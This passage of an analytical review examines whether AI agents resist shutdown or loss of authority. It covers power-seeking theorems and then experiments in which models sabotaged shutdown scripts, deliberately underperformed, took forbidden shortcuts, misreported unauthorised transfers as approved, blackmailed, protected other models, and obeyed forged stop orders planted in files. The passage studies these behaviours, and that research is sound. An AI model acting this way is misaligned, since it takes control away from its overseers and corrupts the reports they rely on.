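The drone example is still useful as a thought experiment because it shows what goes wrong when designers penalise one route at a time. In the earlier example, the mission is worth 100. Attacking the operator takes 5 in effort and carries an expected penalty of 30, for a net loss of 5. Destroying the tower takes more effort, say 15, but nobody thought to penalise it, so it yields a net gain of 15. The penalty only moves the drone to the best remaining route. Penalties prevent evasion only if they cover every route that would otherwise be worthwhile, so somebody has to list those routes in advance.

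Killing the operator helps the drone in the story only if the drone may fire unless someone says no. If it needed a "yes" before each strike, killing the operator would leave nobody to give one, and the drone would be like a nuclear weapon whose crew has no code for the permissive action link. The story is therefore a warning about standing authority with a veto more than about armed drones in general.

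It also blurs the two explanations of overstepping. A drone that learns purely from points would have to attack its operator in training, probably many times, before it learned that this earns it more points, so its behavior would be a learned tendency. A drone that worked out in advance what the tower was for would be acting on an incentive and would need no practice.

### What the theorems prove

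Several researchers have tried to replace stories like this with proofs. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can't leave.

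The argument rests on counting how often the optimal policy avoids shutdown when a reward function's numbers are shuffled among the states in every possible way. Suppose the agent can end up permanently in any of three states: switched off, guarding the mail server or guarding the firewall. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3. If only the long-run average reward matters, the optimal policy is to reach whichever state has the 3. Two of the six ways to assign the rewards put the 3 on "switched off". In the other four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With nine alternatives to shutdown, the share rises to nine in ten.

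Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Being eaten leads to a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most are very different from the game's real scoring.

Another of their results applies better to withdrawing authority because it does not involve shutdown. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of every future that a rival action would allow, plus some more, then under certain conditions on the environment the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the rival. For instance, keeping both the firewall powers and the power to isolate computers leaves more futures open to the agent than keeping only the firewall powers.

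The proofs make strong assumptions: there are finitely many states, the agent sees the whole state, and its policy is exactly optimal. Counting every shuffle equally treats the goals as equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the optimality requirement and find the same tendency in a range of cruder decision methods, provided that changing the rewards can redirect the choice.

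Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this needs an argument they do not supply, since preserving one's options is different from taking as much as possible. The theorems therefore give some support to the idea that an agent would keep the authority it has, but much less to the idea that it would take more.

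General arguments that agents seek power are most informative about an agent whose goal is unknown. The commander knows the mission and can see directly that it depends on the firewall. But training can leave an agent with a goal that its developers did not intend. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers that case. It cites an agent that was trained on a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because getting the coin and getting to the end had fitted the training equally well.

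Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit the training the training-compatible set, and they assume that the agent learns one of them at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where every state it could reach next is also new. Suppose one compatible goal gives a single reward of 10 points for being off and 1 point for each visit to some patrol state, which the agent expects to visit about five times, after discounting later visits. Shutting down is then worth 10 points and patrolling about 5. If the two rewards are swapped, patrolling is worth about 50 points and shutting down 1. Neither state came up in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well. If there are n such patrol states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. With four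 patrol states, at least four in five goals do.

The n/(n + 1) figure depends on the random pick, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. He argues that, if the pick were random, a model that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino snake, because it had never met one. Real models carry over what they have learned. This seems right, and it means that n/(n + 1) is not a forecast. But it doesn't settle which habits carry over. An agent that has learned to honour stop orders may honour a new kind of stop order, while one that has learned to finish every task may finish its current task despite being told to stop.

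The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about a shutdown button in *The Shutdown Problem*. In his setup, the agent can leave the button alone or act to make a press more or less likely. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

According to one theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will reliably act to cause one. The proof has six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory, such as that preferences are transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The contentious assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button and is indifferent to the tampering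 itself.

An agent with no preference either way would escape that theorem, but another theorem shows that such indifference is hard to achieve. Suppose the agent prefers a well-defended network to a badly defended one, and that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. It cannot value shutdown exactly equally to both networks, so an agent that prefers good work to bad will care about the button in at least some situations. The remaining theorem shows that an agent that gives enough weight to the future will sacrifice something now to control the button later, as the base's agent might give up an hour of useful work to protect the next nine. These results are a problem because operators want agents to be patient and to prefer good work to bad. Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes.

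These theorems establish what follows if an agent has a certain kind of goal, so most objections to the argument are to its premises. None of the theorems involves a language model or data about what agents do.

### Does the agent act on a goal, and can it reach the switch?

The argument applies to any agent that compares possible steps by their effect on its mission, whether or not the agent has desires. Companies are trying hard to build such agents, because an agent that didn't make these comparisons would be useless for planning. Today's language-model agents may not make them consistently. An agent might weigh its steps carefully when it chooses which computer to isolate and not at all when it receives a stop order.

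The premise that the agent can affect the withdrawal is the easiest to make false. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, even a system that really prefers to keep going cannot resist an interruption unless it has actions available that can affect the interruption. The base's agent has such actions only because technicians reach it through the network whose firewall it controls. If they used a separate connection, the agent could not affect the withdrawal, whatever its motives.

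### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the most thorough criticism of the general thesis. He separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that something would be useful for an agent to have, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad draws a similar distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

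The five premises allow for this, since one of them is that the agent gains more from evasion than it loses. But the argument then depends much more on that premise. Some people argue that very capable agents will lose little by evading. Gallow replies that a loss is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says the losses are small is already assuming something about what the agent wants.

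He then asks what can be predicted about a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When there are more than two options or several stages, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or allow more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different prize each day for many days and can take only one, she will probably pass up the first, because the prize she likes best is unlikely to come first.

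Favouring more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so random desires will usually favour pulling the trigger.

Like Gallow, Turner and colleagues start from random goals, but they find that most favour avoiding shutdown. Much of the difference comes from what the goals are about. In Turner's model, rewards depend on the state the agent reaches, not how it got there. Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about how she gets there, so she might prefer to secure a network without overriding anyone. Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button plays a similar part in his proof. Whether an agent cares only about outcomes is probably the most important question in the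 dispute, and mathematics won't settle it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that Gallow's objection is much weaker for an agent with a known mission, because nobody draws the mission at random. If a goal needs the agent to operate for some time, shutting it down earlier means by definition that it achieves less of the goal, whatever is true of goals in general. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its size shows that the agent has an incentive, but isn't enough to predict what it will do. This fairly describes the base's agent, since losing the firewall powers does set back its mission, but nobody can deduce from this that it will resist.

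*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but argues that it has limited use for prediction, because often no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. If the base's agent had to give up either its firewall powers or its power to isolate computers, the commander could not use the thesis to predict which it would keep. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which a network-defence agent on one base does not have.

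### Giving up the goal instead

Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, does not oblige an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she will paint on the first day, while she has the goal, but not on the second, when she no longer has it. She therefore never fails to pursue a goal that she has.

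A critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still has the goal, and keeping it is a necessary means to a blue wall. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, Southan answered that the claim is only that dropping a goal is not irrational in itself. Keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and an AI system might keep its goals for other reasons.

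Another participant put the disagreement in terms of how an agent scores the future. If it scores every later day by its present goal, it will protect that goal. If it scores each day by the goal it will have then, it has no reason to protect its present goal, but it has a reason to swap it for one that is very easy to achieve, which would make it a poor network defender.

The timing objection does not help the commander who takes away the firewall powers. At 14:10 the agent still has the goal of keeping intruders out but lacks the means, so it has the goal while it is failing at it. But the objection does suggest withdrawing authority another way, by changing the mission. If the agent is indifferent to getting a new goal, the commander could tell it that its job is now to write a report on the morning's intrusions, and it would have no further use for the firewall. This works only if the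 new goal replaces the old one. If the agent treated the report as an extra task, it would have the same incentive as before to keep its firewall powers.

### Missions with a fixed end

Gallow points out that if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. Many real tasks are similarly short, so there is little time for anyone to withdraw the agent's authority, and the agent has no further use for it once the task is over. Carrying on is not always the best way to serve a longer task either, because another system may be able to take over.

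Suppose the mission's value of 100 builds up evenly over the ten hours from 14:00 to midnight, the chance of withdrawal stays at 0.3, and evading withdrawal reduces the value by 5. With ten hours to go, evasion has an expected net gain of 25. With one hour to go, the agent can lose only 10, so evasion would save an expected 3 and lose 5. The break-even point is at about 22:20. On a short task, an agent may never have enough at stake to make evasion worthwhile.

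The agent's incentive to keep its authority depends on whether the end date is in the goal or only in the grant. The base's grant runs out at midnight, but its goal of keeping intruders off the base's computers has no end. The agent therefore knows in advance that it is certain to lose its authority, and its incentive to do something about that is at its strongest. Writing "until midnight" into the goal would remove the problem, but the agent would then have no reason to care what happens at 00:05. It might leave a firewall change half made or hand over nothing to the next shift. Builders could add a tidy handover to the goal, but they would then need to decide when the handover ends.

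### Limits inside the goal

The remaining premise is that nothing in the goal outweighs the gain from evasion. A builder can make this premise false by giving the agent the goal of keeping intruders out within whatever authority the commander allows. Thorstad argues that the general argument has overlooked this. Agents may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and keeping authority could serve one of them without serving all of them together.

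He makes the same point about Thornley's theorem with the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it but drops it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop, and a request can change those preferences in two ways. First, the request is evidence, because a human who wants the agent to stop has probably seen something wrong. The off-switch game, a well-known model of an agent that is unsure what its human wants, builds on this idea. Second, if the agent cares about human wishes, disobeying a request is itself a bad outcome, so the agent is no longer indifferent to tampering with the button.

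Thorstad concludes that the case for expecting resistance is incomplete, which is a persuasive answer to the general argument. But he is addressing the claim that agents would resist while causing an existential catastrophe, one that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An agent would have to care very little about people to ignore an urgent warning of that. The commander's order at 14:00 concerns only a supply convoy, and an agent that cares about the people on the base could conclude that keeping intruders out serves them better than getting the trucks away on time. Caring about people is therefore a weaker safeguard in routine withdrawals than when a catastrophe is at stake.

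If the builder gives the limit a fixed weight, it fails once the stakes are high enough. Suppose the goal counts overriding a withdrawal as a loss of 40. Unlike the penalty, this loss applies whether or not anyone catches the agent. On the mission worth 100, it turns evasion from a gain of 25 into a loss of 15. On a mission worth 200, the agent still gains 15 by evading.

An absolute limit, which rules out acting on withdrawn authority whatever the stakes, avoids this problem but has two others. The agent might not count a substitute, such as the firewall rule, as a breach. The limit also takes effect only when the commander withdraws the authority, so the agent still has a reason to make withdrawal less likely beforehand. It could do so without breaking any rule, for example by leaving the convoy's troubles out of its noon report. Soares and colleagues included honesty towards the programmers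 among their requirements for much the same reason.

Even an agent that fully accepts its limits has to decide whether an order is genuine. Intruders on the base's network would want to send it a convincing message telling it to stand down, so a good defender should be suspicious of such messages. The more the agent doubts the order, the less the order counts as evidence and the more reason its mission gives it to carry on. A builder who relies on the agent to respect withdrawal therefore also has to give it a reliable way to recognise the commander.

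## What AI agents do when told to stop, and why

Whether an agent satisfies the five premises doesn't settle whether it will stop when told to. Since 2025, researchers have tested what models do by giving them a task and then telling them to stop. Most models stop most of the time. When one doesn't, changing one feature of the test can help show whether the cause is an incentive or a learned tendency, because the two should respond differently to the change.

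### Where a habit of carrying on could come from

One possible reason agents keep working after being told to stop is that their training rewards finishing. Developers commonly train agents by letting them attempt a task, checking the result with a program and strengthening whatever led to a pass. If nobody interrupts the model during training, it is never rewarded for stopping halfway.

Another source of resistance to shutdown is text. Models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who plead for their lives and has a fair number of computers that won't let anyone switch them off. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a test of how easily such attitudes spread. Researchers trained a model on short answers, such as a reply to "Are you alive?" that denied being biologically alive and then explained why its continued operation mattered.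 Another model then talked to it for up to eight turns about being shut down, replaced or locked out. In one conversation, the trained model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, and it argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. A handful of texts about one subject can therefore change what a model argues in quite different situations. But the researchers wrote those texts for the purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training text has the same effect.

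Training on human ratings may also contribute. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), the AI researcher Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires in 2023 and found that they expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more of this training. Questionnaire answers are only weak evidence of what the same model would do when managing a firewall.

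Unclear instructions can produce the same behaviour in an agent that has no such habit. If a person tells an agent to solve ten problems and also to allow a shutdown that arrives after the third, the agent has to guess which instruction matters more. If it guesses wrong, it looks like it is resisting. This is the easiest cause to fix, but it comes back whenever somebody writes careless instructions.

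### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can learn little about why agents fail to comply from the rate of non-compliance alone. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a new model that interferes with shutdowns less often than the old one. The new model may be less inclined to preserve itself, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with anything people set up. The difference would matter if the model faced a threat that did not look like a shutdown. To find out which explanation is right, researchers can change one thing at a time and see how the rate changes.

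| Change to the test | Incentive | Habit of finishing | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions put stopping first | Non-compliance ends if the goal came from the instructions, but not if it came from training | May fall, depending on the wording | Ends |
| More depends on the task | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Carrying on would achieve nothing | Ends | Continues | Continues |
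| A stop order is likely but has not come | The agent may act to prevent it | The agent works as usual | The agent works as usual |

The second and third rows follow from the earlier arithmetic, because an agent gains more from evasion when the mission is worth more, and gains nothing if evasion saves none of that value. The last row is less decisive than it looks, because a model that has learned from stories about machines fighting shutdown might act early in any situation that resembles one of those stories.

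Researchers can also mislead themselves. Models misbehave so rarely that researchers usually adjust a scenario until some misbehaviour appears. If the resulting scenario includes a company's plan to discontinue the model, removing that threat will probably reduce the misbehaviour. But almost any change would have reduced it somewhat, because the researchers had picked the version that happened to produce the most. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting their scenarios on random mixtures of conditions and randomly chosen models.

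### The maths problems

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known test. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model asked for maths problems one at a time and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when Palisade had warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models did this less often. The rates varied widely, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives the highest as 97%, under explicit instructions not to interfere.

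Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several variants. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, which had counted only successful sabotage. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so looking around first was a failure even if the model complied afterwards.

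| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Some of the earlier failures had been misunderstandings. For example, Gemini sometimes did nothing because it interpreted that as the way to accept a shutdown, so the team told it to keep asking for problems.

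The team also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. When the model failed to comply after the advance instruction, it typically wrote that it had to find a way to finish the maths or at least save its answers. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

These results are strong evidence that unclear instructions caused the resistance in this test. They also count against the explanation that models have a drive to survive, which the threat of replacement should have provoked. A model that complies in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, and the team warned that resistance might reappear in a modified test. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a replication in which clearer instructions again ended the resistance, but it covered only o4-mini, with 100 runs.

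In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade also moved the instruction between the user's message and the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of everything else. According to Perez, models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt. This is worrying for the base, because the system prompt is the natural place for a commander's standing rules. In the title of their 2026 journal paper, Palisade's researchers attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks.

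One commenter on the forum where DeepMind's team published its conclusion objected that clearer instructions are a patch. The commenter argued that the model had still worked out that a shutdown would get in the way of its task, which is the reasoning people worry about, and that this reasoning was not strong enough to override an explicit order. One of the investigators replied that the model only needed to work out that this shutdown would stop this task. The test gave no evidence of a general tendency to stay on, whatever the task.

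The commenter seems right that "unclear instructions" and "incentive" are compatible explanations here. Gemini's written reasoning was about finishing the maths, so it had an incentive in the sense of the five premises. Clearer instructions removed that incentive by changing the goal, since a model that understands its job as "do the maths unless told to stop" loses nothing by stopping. The investigator is right that this incentive came from the user's instructions and went away when they changed, but a goal acquired in training might persist.

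In a similar case, described in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya gave models an arithmetic test after telling them, in a file, that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed by further training. DeepSeek's R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning showed that it had combined two sentences in the instructions and concluded that the user wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya made the user's intention clearer but left the threat in the file, the share of low scores fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another, roughly what ordinary mistakes would produce. For o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

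The case against self-preservation as the explanation is good for R1 but weaker for o3, because OpenAI does not publish o3's full reasoning. When a critic of *Why did my model do that?* disputed that confusion explained o3's behaviour, one of the investigators agreed that they had overstated the conclusion.

### Higher stakes, and whether carrying on pays

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to raise the stakes more systematically than DeepMind had with its replacement warning. It used seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do, such as finishing an analysis before the rented computer running the analysis shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in the basic version the rules forbade the shortcut. The study then changed one condition at a time and ran ten models through every version three times, for 1,680 runs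 in total.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the agent that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding that its own existence was at stake lowered it by half a percentage point. But when the official procedure could not finish the job, the rate rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210.

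In two further versions, the rules permitted the shortcut. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it would help with the task and in fewer than 1% when it would not.

So the agents responded to whether a shortcut worked but not to how much was at stake, though an incentive would predict both. The models may simply try to finish whatever task they have, starting the proper way and only occasionally looking for another when it fails, without weighing the task's value against the consequences of breaking a rule. Of the 83 cases where the records clearly showed a shortcut aimed at the task, 74 had begun with the official procedure. This looks more like a habit of finishing tasks, applied with some skill, than like the calculation in the earlier example. The evidence is moderate at best, because telling a model that a task is critical may not convince it, and the comparison of useful and useless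 shortcuts covered only permitted ones.

The version with the blocked procedure most resembles the situation at the base at 14:00, when the agent keeps its job but loses one way of doing it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe two models facing a blocked procedure in which a cloud budget was still 500 credits short after every approved saving. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the finance department's approval. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

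Small changes made GPT-5.5's response more common. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they could not finish. These figures are rough, with 18 runs per version, but they suggest that some agents overstep partly because nobody has told them what to do when they cannot finish. An agent's account of its work can also be wrong. In a few runs of the same experiments, the final report described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved" or claimed that the agent had left shutdown controls alone when it had changed them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat this as proof of deliberate deception.

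Järviniemi and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale, collecting 628,653 responses from 23 models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, across 11 scenarios. In each scenario the model had a chance to do something its users would disapprove of, such as ignoring a security alert. They independently varied 12 features, six that should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's, and six that should not, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text.

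Both groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and the strategic group did not become more important in more capable models. Goals and goal conflicts had large effects, nearly always in the expected direction. Changing whether the disapproved act would achieve its purpose had only a small effect. This is some evidence against an incentive as the explanation, since an agent that chooses acts for their results should be strongly influenced by whether they work. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may not have noticed the change, which was often subtle, and that nobody measured what the models believed about it.

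The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In *Instrumental Choices*, an agent discovered that a shortcut was useful when it hit an obstacle during the task. In *Propensity Inference*, the agent had to infer from a description whether an act would work. Models may respond to immediate obstacles and pay much less attention to later consequences. Such an agent would be more of a problem for the commander at 14:10, when the missing power first obstructs its work, than at 13:50, when the withdrawal is still only a prospect.

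### Stop orders in the middle of ordinary work

Tests built around a shutdown tend to be recognizable as tests, so *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) uses records of agents doing ordinary work. It cuts a record at a random point, inserts a stop order and asks a model for its next move. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the harness to check the order's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. It can also ignore the order and ask to run another command, which the harness blocks.

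The tests used 50 items from each of three sets. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are standard collections of programming tasks, and SWE-chat is a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Seven models, six wordings of the order and ten cutting points per item made 63,000 tests. The six messages ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to notices that production was down, that the requesting team had cancelled the task, or that the agent had nearly used up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and operators pay for.

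The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Qwen failed in only 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench, so a model's behaviour on one set was a poor guide to its behaviour on another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets.

Unclear instructions can't explain all of this. In 61% of the SWE-chat failures, the model asked for a signature check, learned that the order was genuine, and still did not comply. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the order and then postponed stopping, explaining that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. However, the SWE-chat failure rate also includes replies that hardly count as resistance. In 18.5% of the failures for which Biyani and colleagues have a stated reason, the model agreed to stop and asked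 for no extra time, but picked the "postpone" command.

A separate model sorted the reasons the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious (39%), and most of those replies came from Qwen. On SWE-chat, it was that the task came first (26%). In 52% of the failures on SWE-bench, the agent gave no justification and carried on with the technical work. Some agents took the order as a reason to hurry. After the message about its token budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The agents' stated reasons may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

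Comparing differently worded stop orders gives a rough test of whether agents carry on because they have an incentive to complete the task. The cancellation message said that nobody would use the agent's changes, so the agent had nothing to gain by finishing. As the incentive explanation predicts, this message produced the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three sets, between 0.3% and 1.1%. But when Biyani and colleagues ran the tests without signatures, a bare notice that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt produced less non-compliance than the cancellation message, even though it gave the agent no reason to think its work was worthless.

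The timing also fits both explanations. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a task to 1.2% near the end, partly because more agents claimed to be nearly finished. A habit of finishing would explain this rise, but so would an incentive, because a fix is worth nothing until the agent submits it, and near the end a single extra step saves all the work. On Terminal-Bench the rate was highest in the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

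The results in *ShutdownMod* somewhat favour learned tendencies as the explanation. Failures to stop vary with the type of task and the phrasing of the order in ways that the value of the work doesn't explain. They also vary between models from one company. In a separate run on SWE-bench with only the plain stop message and no signatures, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of 50 tasks, while three other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, stopped every time. All four presumably had the same reason to finish, so the difference probably comes from their training.

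### Genuine orders and forged ones

Without the signature check, agents have to judge from the text alone whether an order comes from their operator. Biyani and colleagues reran the six messages this way and found much more non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from zero to 23.0%.

The published comparison exaggerates the difference for most models, because the two sets of runs count failures differently. Runs without the signature check counted every reply that did not stop as non-compliance, while runs with the check left out replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or garbled ones. It is fairer to compare the share of all replies that did not stop in each set. The rise is then smaller for some models but still large, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it becomes a fall, perhaps because the model had trouble with the extra reply format.

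The table gives these shares for Terminal-Bench and the results of another experiment. In that experiment, Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's message in files and query results that the agent read during its task, as an intruder might, so the right response was to ignore it.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Forged orders obeyed, out of 32 |
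|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 forged orders. The models that stopped most often for their operator were mostly the easiest to stop with a forged order, and the models that ignored forged orders also ignored many real ones. At the base, an agent like Gemini would stand down at 14:00 when the commander told it to, but it would probably also stand down at 02:00 if an intruder left the right sentence in a log file.

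This makes non-compliance in unsigned tests hard to interpret, since some of what looks like resistance is the suspicion that a good defender needs. A signature check ought to help agents both obey genuine orders and reject forged ones, but the experiments confirm only the first benefit, because every order in the signed runs was genuine. Nobody has yet shown that an agent with a way to check an order will use it on a forgery. Many models didn't check even the genuine orders. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a confirmed signature in only 7% of its Terminal-Bench tests but stopped in nearly all of them, so it was mostly obeying orders it hadn't confirmed.

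These tests are more reassuring than most because separate models judged the SWE-chat transcripts no more likely to be tests than records of real use, and because the orders interrupted ordinary work, as they would in practice. But the harness never ran the commands, so a reply of "stop" shows only what the model chose at that moment.

Biyani and colleagues point out two larger gaps in their tests. The tests measure only what an agent does after a stop order arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. They also cover only goals given in the agent's instructions, so they cannot show how it would behave if it had picked up a different goal in training.

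### Before the order comes

The best sign that an agent has an incentive to resist being stopped is that it acts before any order arrives. Anthropic ran the first large set of relevant experiments in 2025, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where the model faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Some of the models turned to blackmail or leaked confidential information without being told to.

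The models acted to head off a loss of authority, as an incentive would predict, but the evidence for that explanation is much weaker than it first appears. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until the behaviour appeared, which shows that it can happen but reveals little about how often or why. The models also behaved differently depending on whether they thought the situation was real. And a fictional office with a threatened machine and a guilty secret is close to the plot of many stories, so a model may have been completing the story.

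Results for later models are more mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues adapted some of Anthropic's scenarios to test 23 models. Threats and conflicts of goals still increased misbehaviour on average, but the effect of threats was inconsistent across models and scenarios. Their first attempts at building scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models reacted strongly to conflicts of goals, but transcripts from one scenario showed that the "misbehaviour" was the model asking its user for clarification before sending an urgent email. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked that they seemed to be in a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to trust as well.

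One of the scenarios directly tests prevention. An assistant decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Suppressing it would be a smaller version of the base agent leaving the convoy's troubles out of its noon report. The commander would most want this kind of test, because no stop order would reveal the problem.

Another design asks a model to judge its own replacement. In a 2026 study by Migliarini and colleagues, which *Existential Indifference* summarises, a model decides whether a company should upgrade its software. In one version the model is the system in use, and in the other it is the candidate to replace it. A model favours itself if it calls the switch too disruptive when it is the system in use but dismisses the same disruption when it is the candidate. Unclear instructions can't explain the difference,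 because everything else stays the same. But the bias appears in the model's advice, not its actions, and it could come equally well from an incentive or from imitating people, who also tend to find reasons to keep their own jobs.

In 2026, Potter and colleagues reported cases in which models acted to protect another model from shutdown. According to the theory, an agent has a reason to do this only if the other model is useful to its mission. The base's agent has such a reason to protect its two delegates, which do much of its work. When a model protects another that does nothing for its task, the likelier explanation is a learned tendency, perhaps from human writing about loyalty. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count the study among those that rely on unusual pressure, so it is weak evidence about routine work. Still, it is a reason for operators to cancel delegates' authority themselves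 instead of asking the main agent to do it.

The remaining worry is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal it acquired in training. In 2026, Hopman and colleagues looked for scheming in realistic scenarios where agents could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Hopman's team rarely found it, according to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. This counts against current models having hidden goals strong enough to show up in ordinary work, although a model that hid its goals well would also produce a low rate.

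Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of this general kind and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. None of the 19 scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, so they are limited evidence of what the latest agents would do.

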